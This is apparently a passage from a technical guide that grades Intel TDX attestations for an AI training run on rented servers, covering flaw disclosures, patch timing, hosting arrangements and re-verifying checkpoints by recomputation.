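Suppose the developer rented bare-metal servers in a provider's guarded data centre and controlled the hypervisor but had no physical access. The later verdict is based on what was public in early December 2026, since nobody can know yet what will be public in 2033.

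| Attestation | Status when signed | Verdict of the time | Status under number 21 | Grade with later knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025, before the disclosure | UpToDate | Accepted | OutOfDate | Fair |
| 12 February 2026, disclosed but unpatched | OutOfDate | Accepted, two days into the grace period | OutOfDate | Weak |
| 20 February 2026, patched | UpToDate | Accepted | UpToDate | Fair |

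The developer met the standard in force on each of the three dates. If the operator had not installed the fix by 25 February, an attestation from that day would have failed.

With later knowledge, the December attestation is graded "fair" because the developer controlled the hypervisor and could have exploited flaws in the TDX module, but those flaws weren't public yet. TEE.fail was public, but it required physical access. By 12 February, the module flaws were public and the servers still had them, so the attestation from that date is weak. Under number 21, both attestations have the same status, and only the evidence date separates them.

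The attestation of 20 February isn't strong, even though the servers had the fix. The new module still contained the flaws that Intel disclosed in August 2026, and the policy assumes that someone who controlled the hypervisor could have exploited them. TEE.fail also applies. If the operator replaced the module at runtime, the virtual machine may have started on the old one. Intel's appraisal guide lists a status, "TDRelaunchAdvised", apparently for a virtual machine that should be relaunched. A complete policy would need a rule for that status.

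The grades depend on the hosting arrangement. If the provider had run the hypervisor, all three attestations would be graded fair. If the servers had been in the developer's own building, all three would be graded weak because of TEE.fail, and no update could have improved the grades.

For attestations from the day of disclosure, the hour also matters. Intel normally updates its services at around 11 p.m. Pacific time (07:00 UTC the next day), so a verifier that checked a server at noon UTC on 10 February could not yet have obtained number 21.

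The final checkpoint needs its own grade. Its weights depend on every earlier checkpoint in the chain, so without other evidence its grade can't be better than that of the lowest-graded stretch of training. In this case, that stretch is the 36 segments from noon on 10 February to noon on 16 February. Recomputing all 36 would take about 147,000 GPU-hours, 5% of the original run. If the results matched closely enough, the examiner could accept that the weights of 16 February followed from those of 10 February, even if the host had tampered with the TDX module, and grade the final checkpoint as fair.

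This requires 37 checkpoints, or 18.5 terabytes. When a vendor discloses a relevant flaw during a run, the developer should therefore stop deleting checkpoints until every server has the fix.
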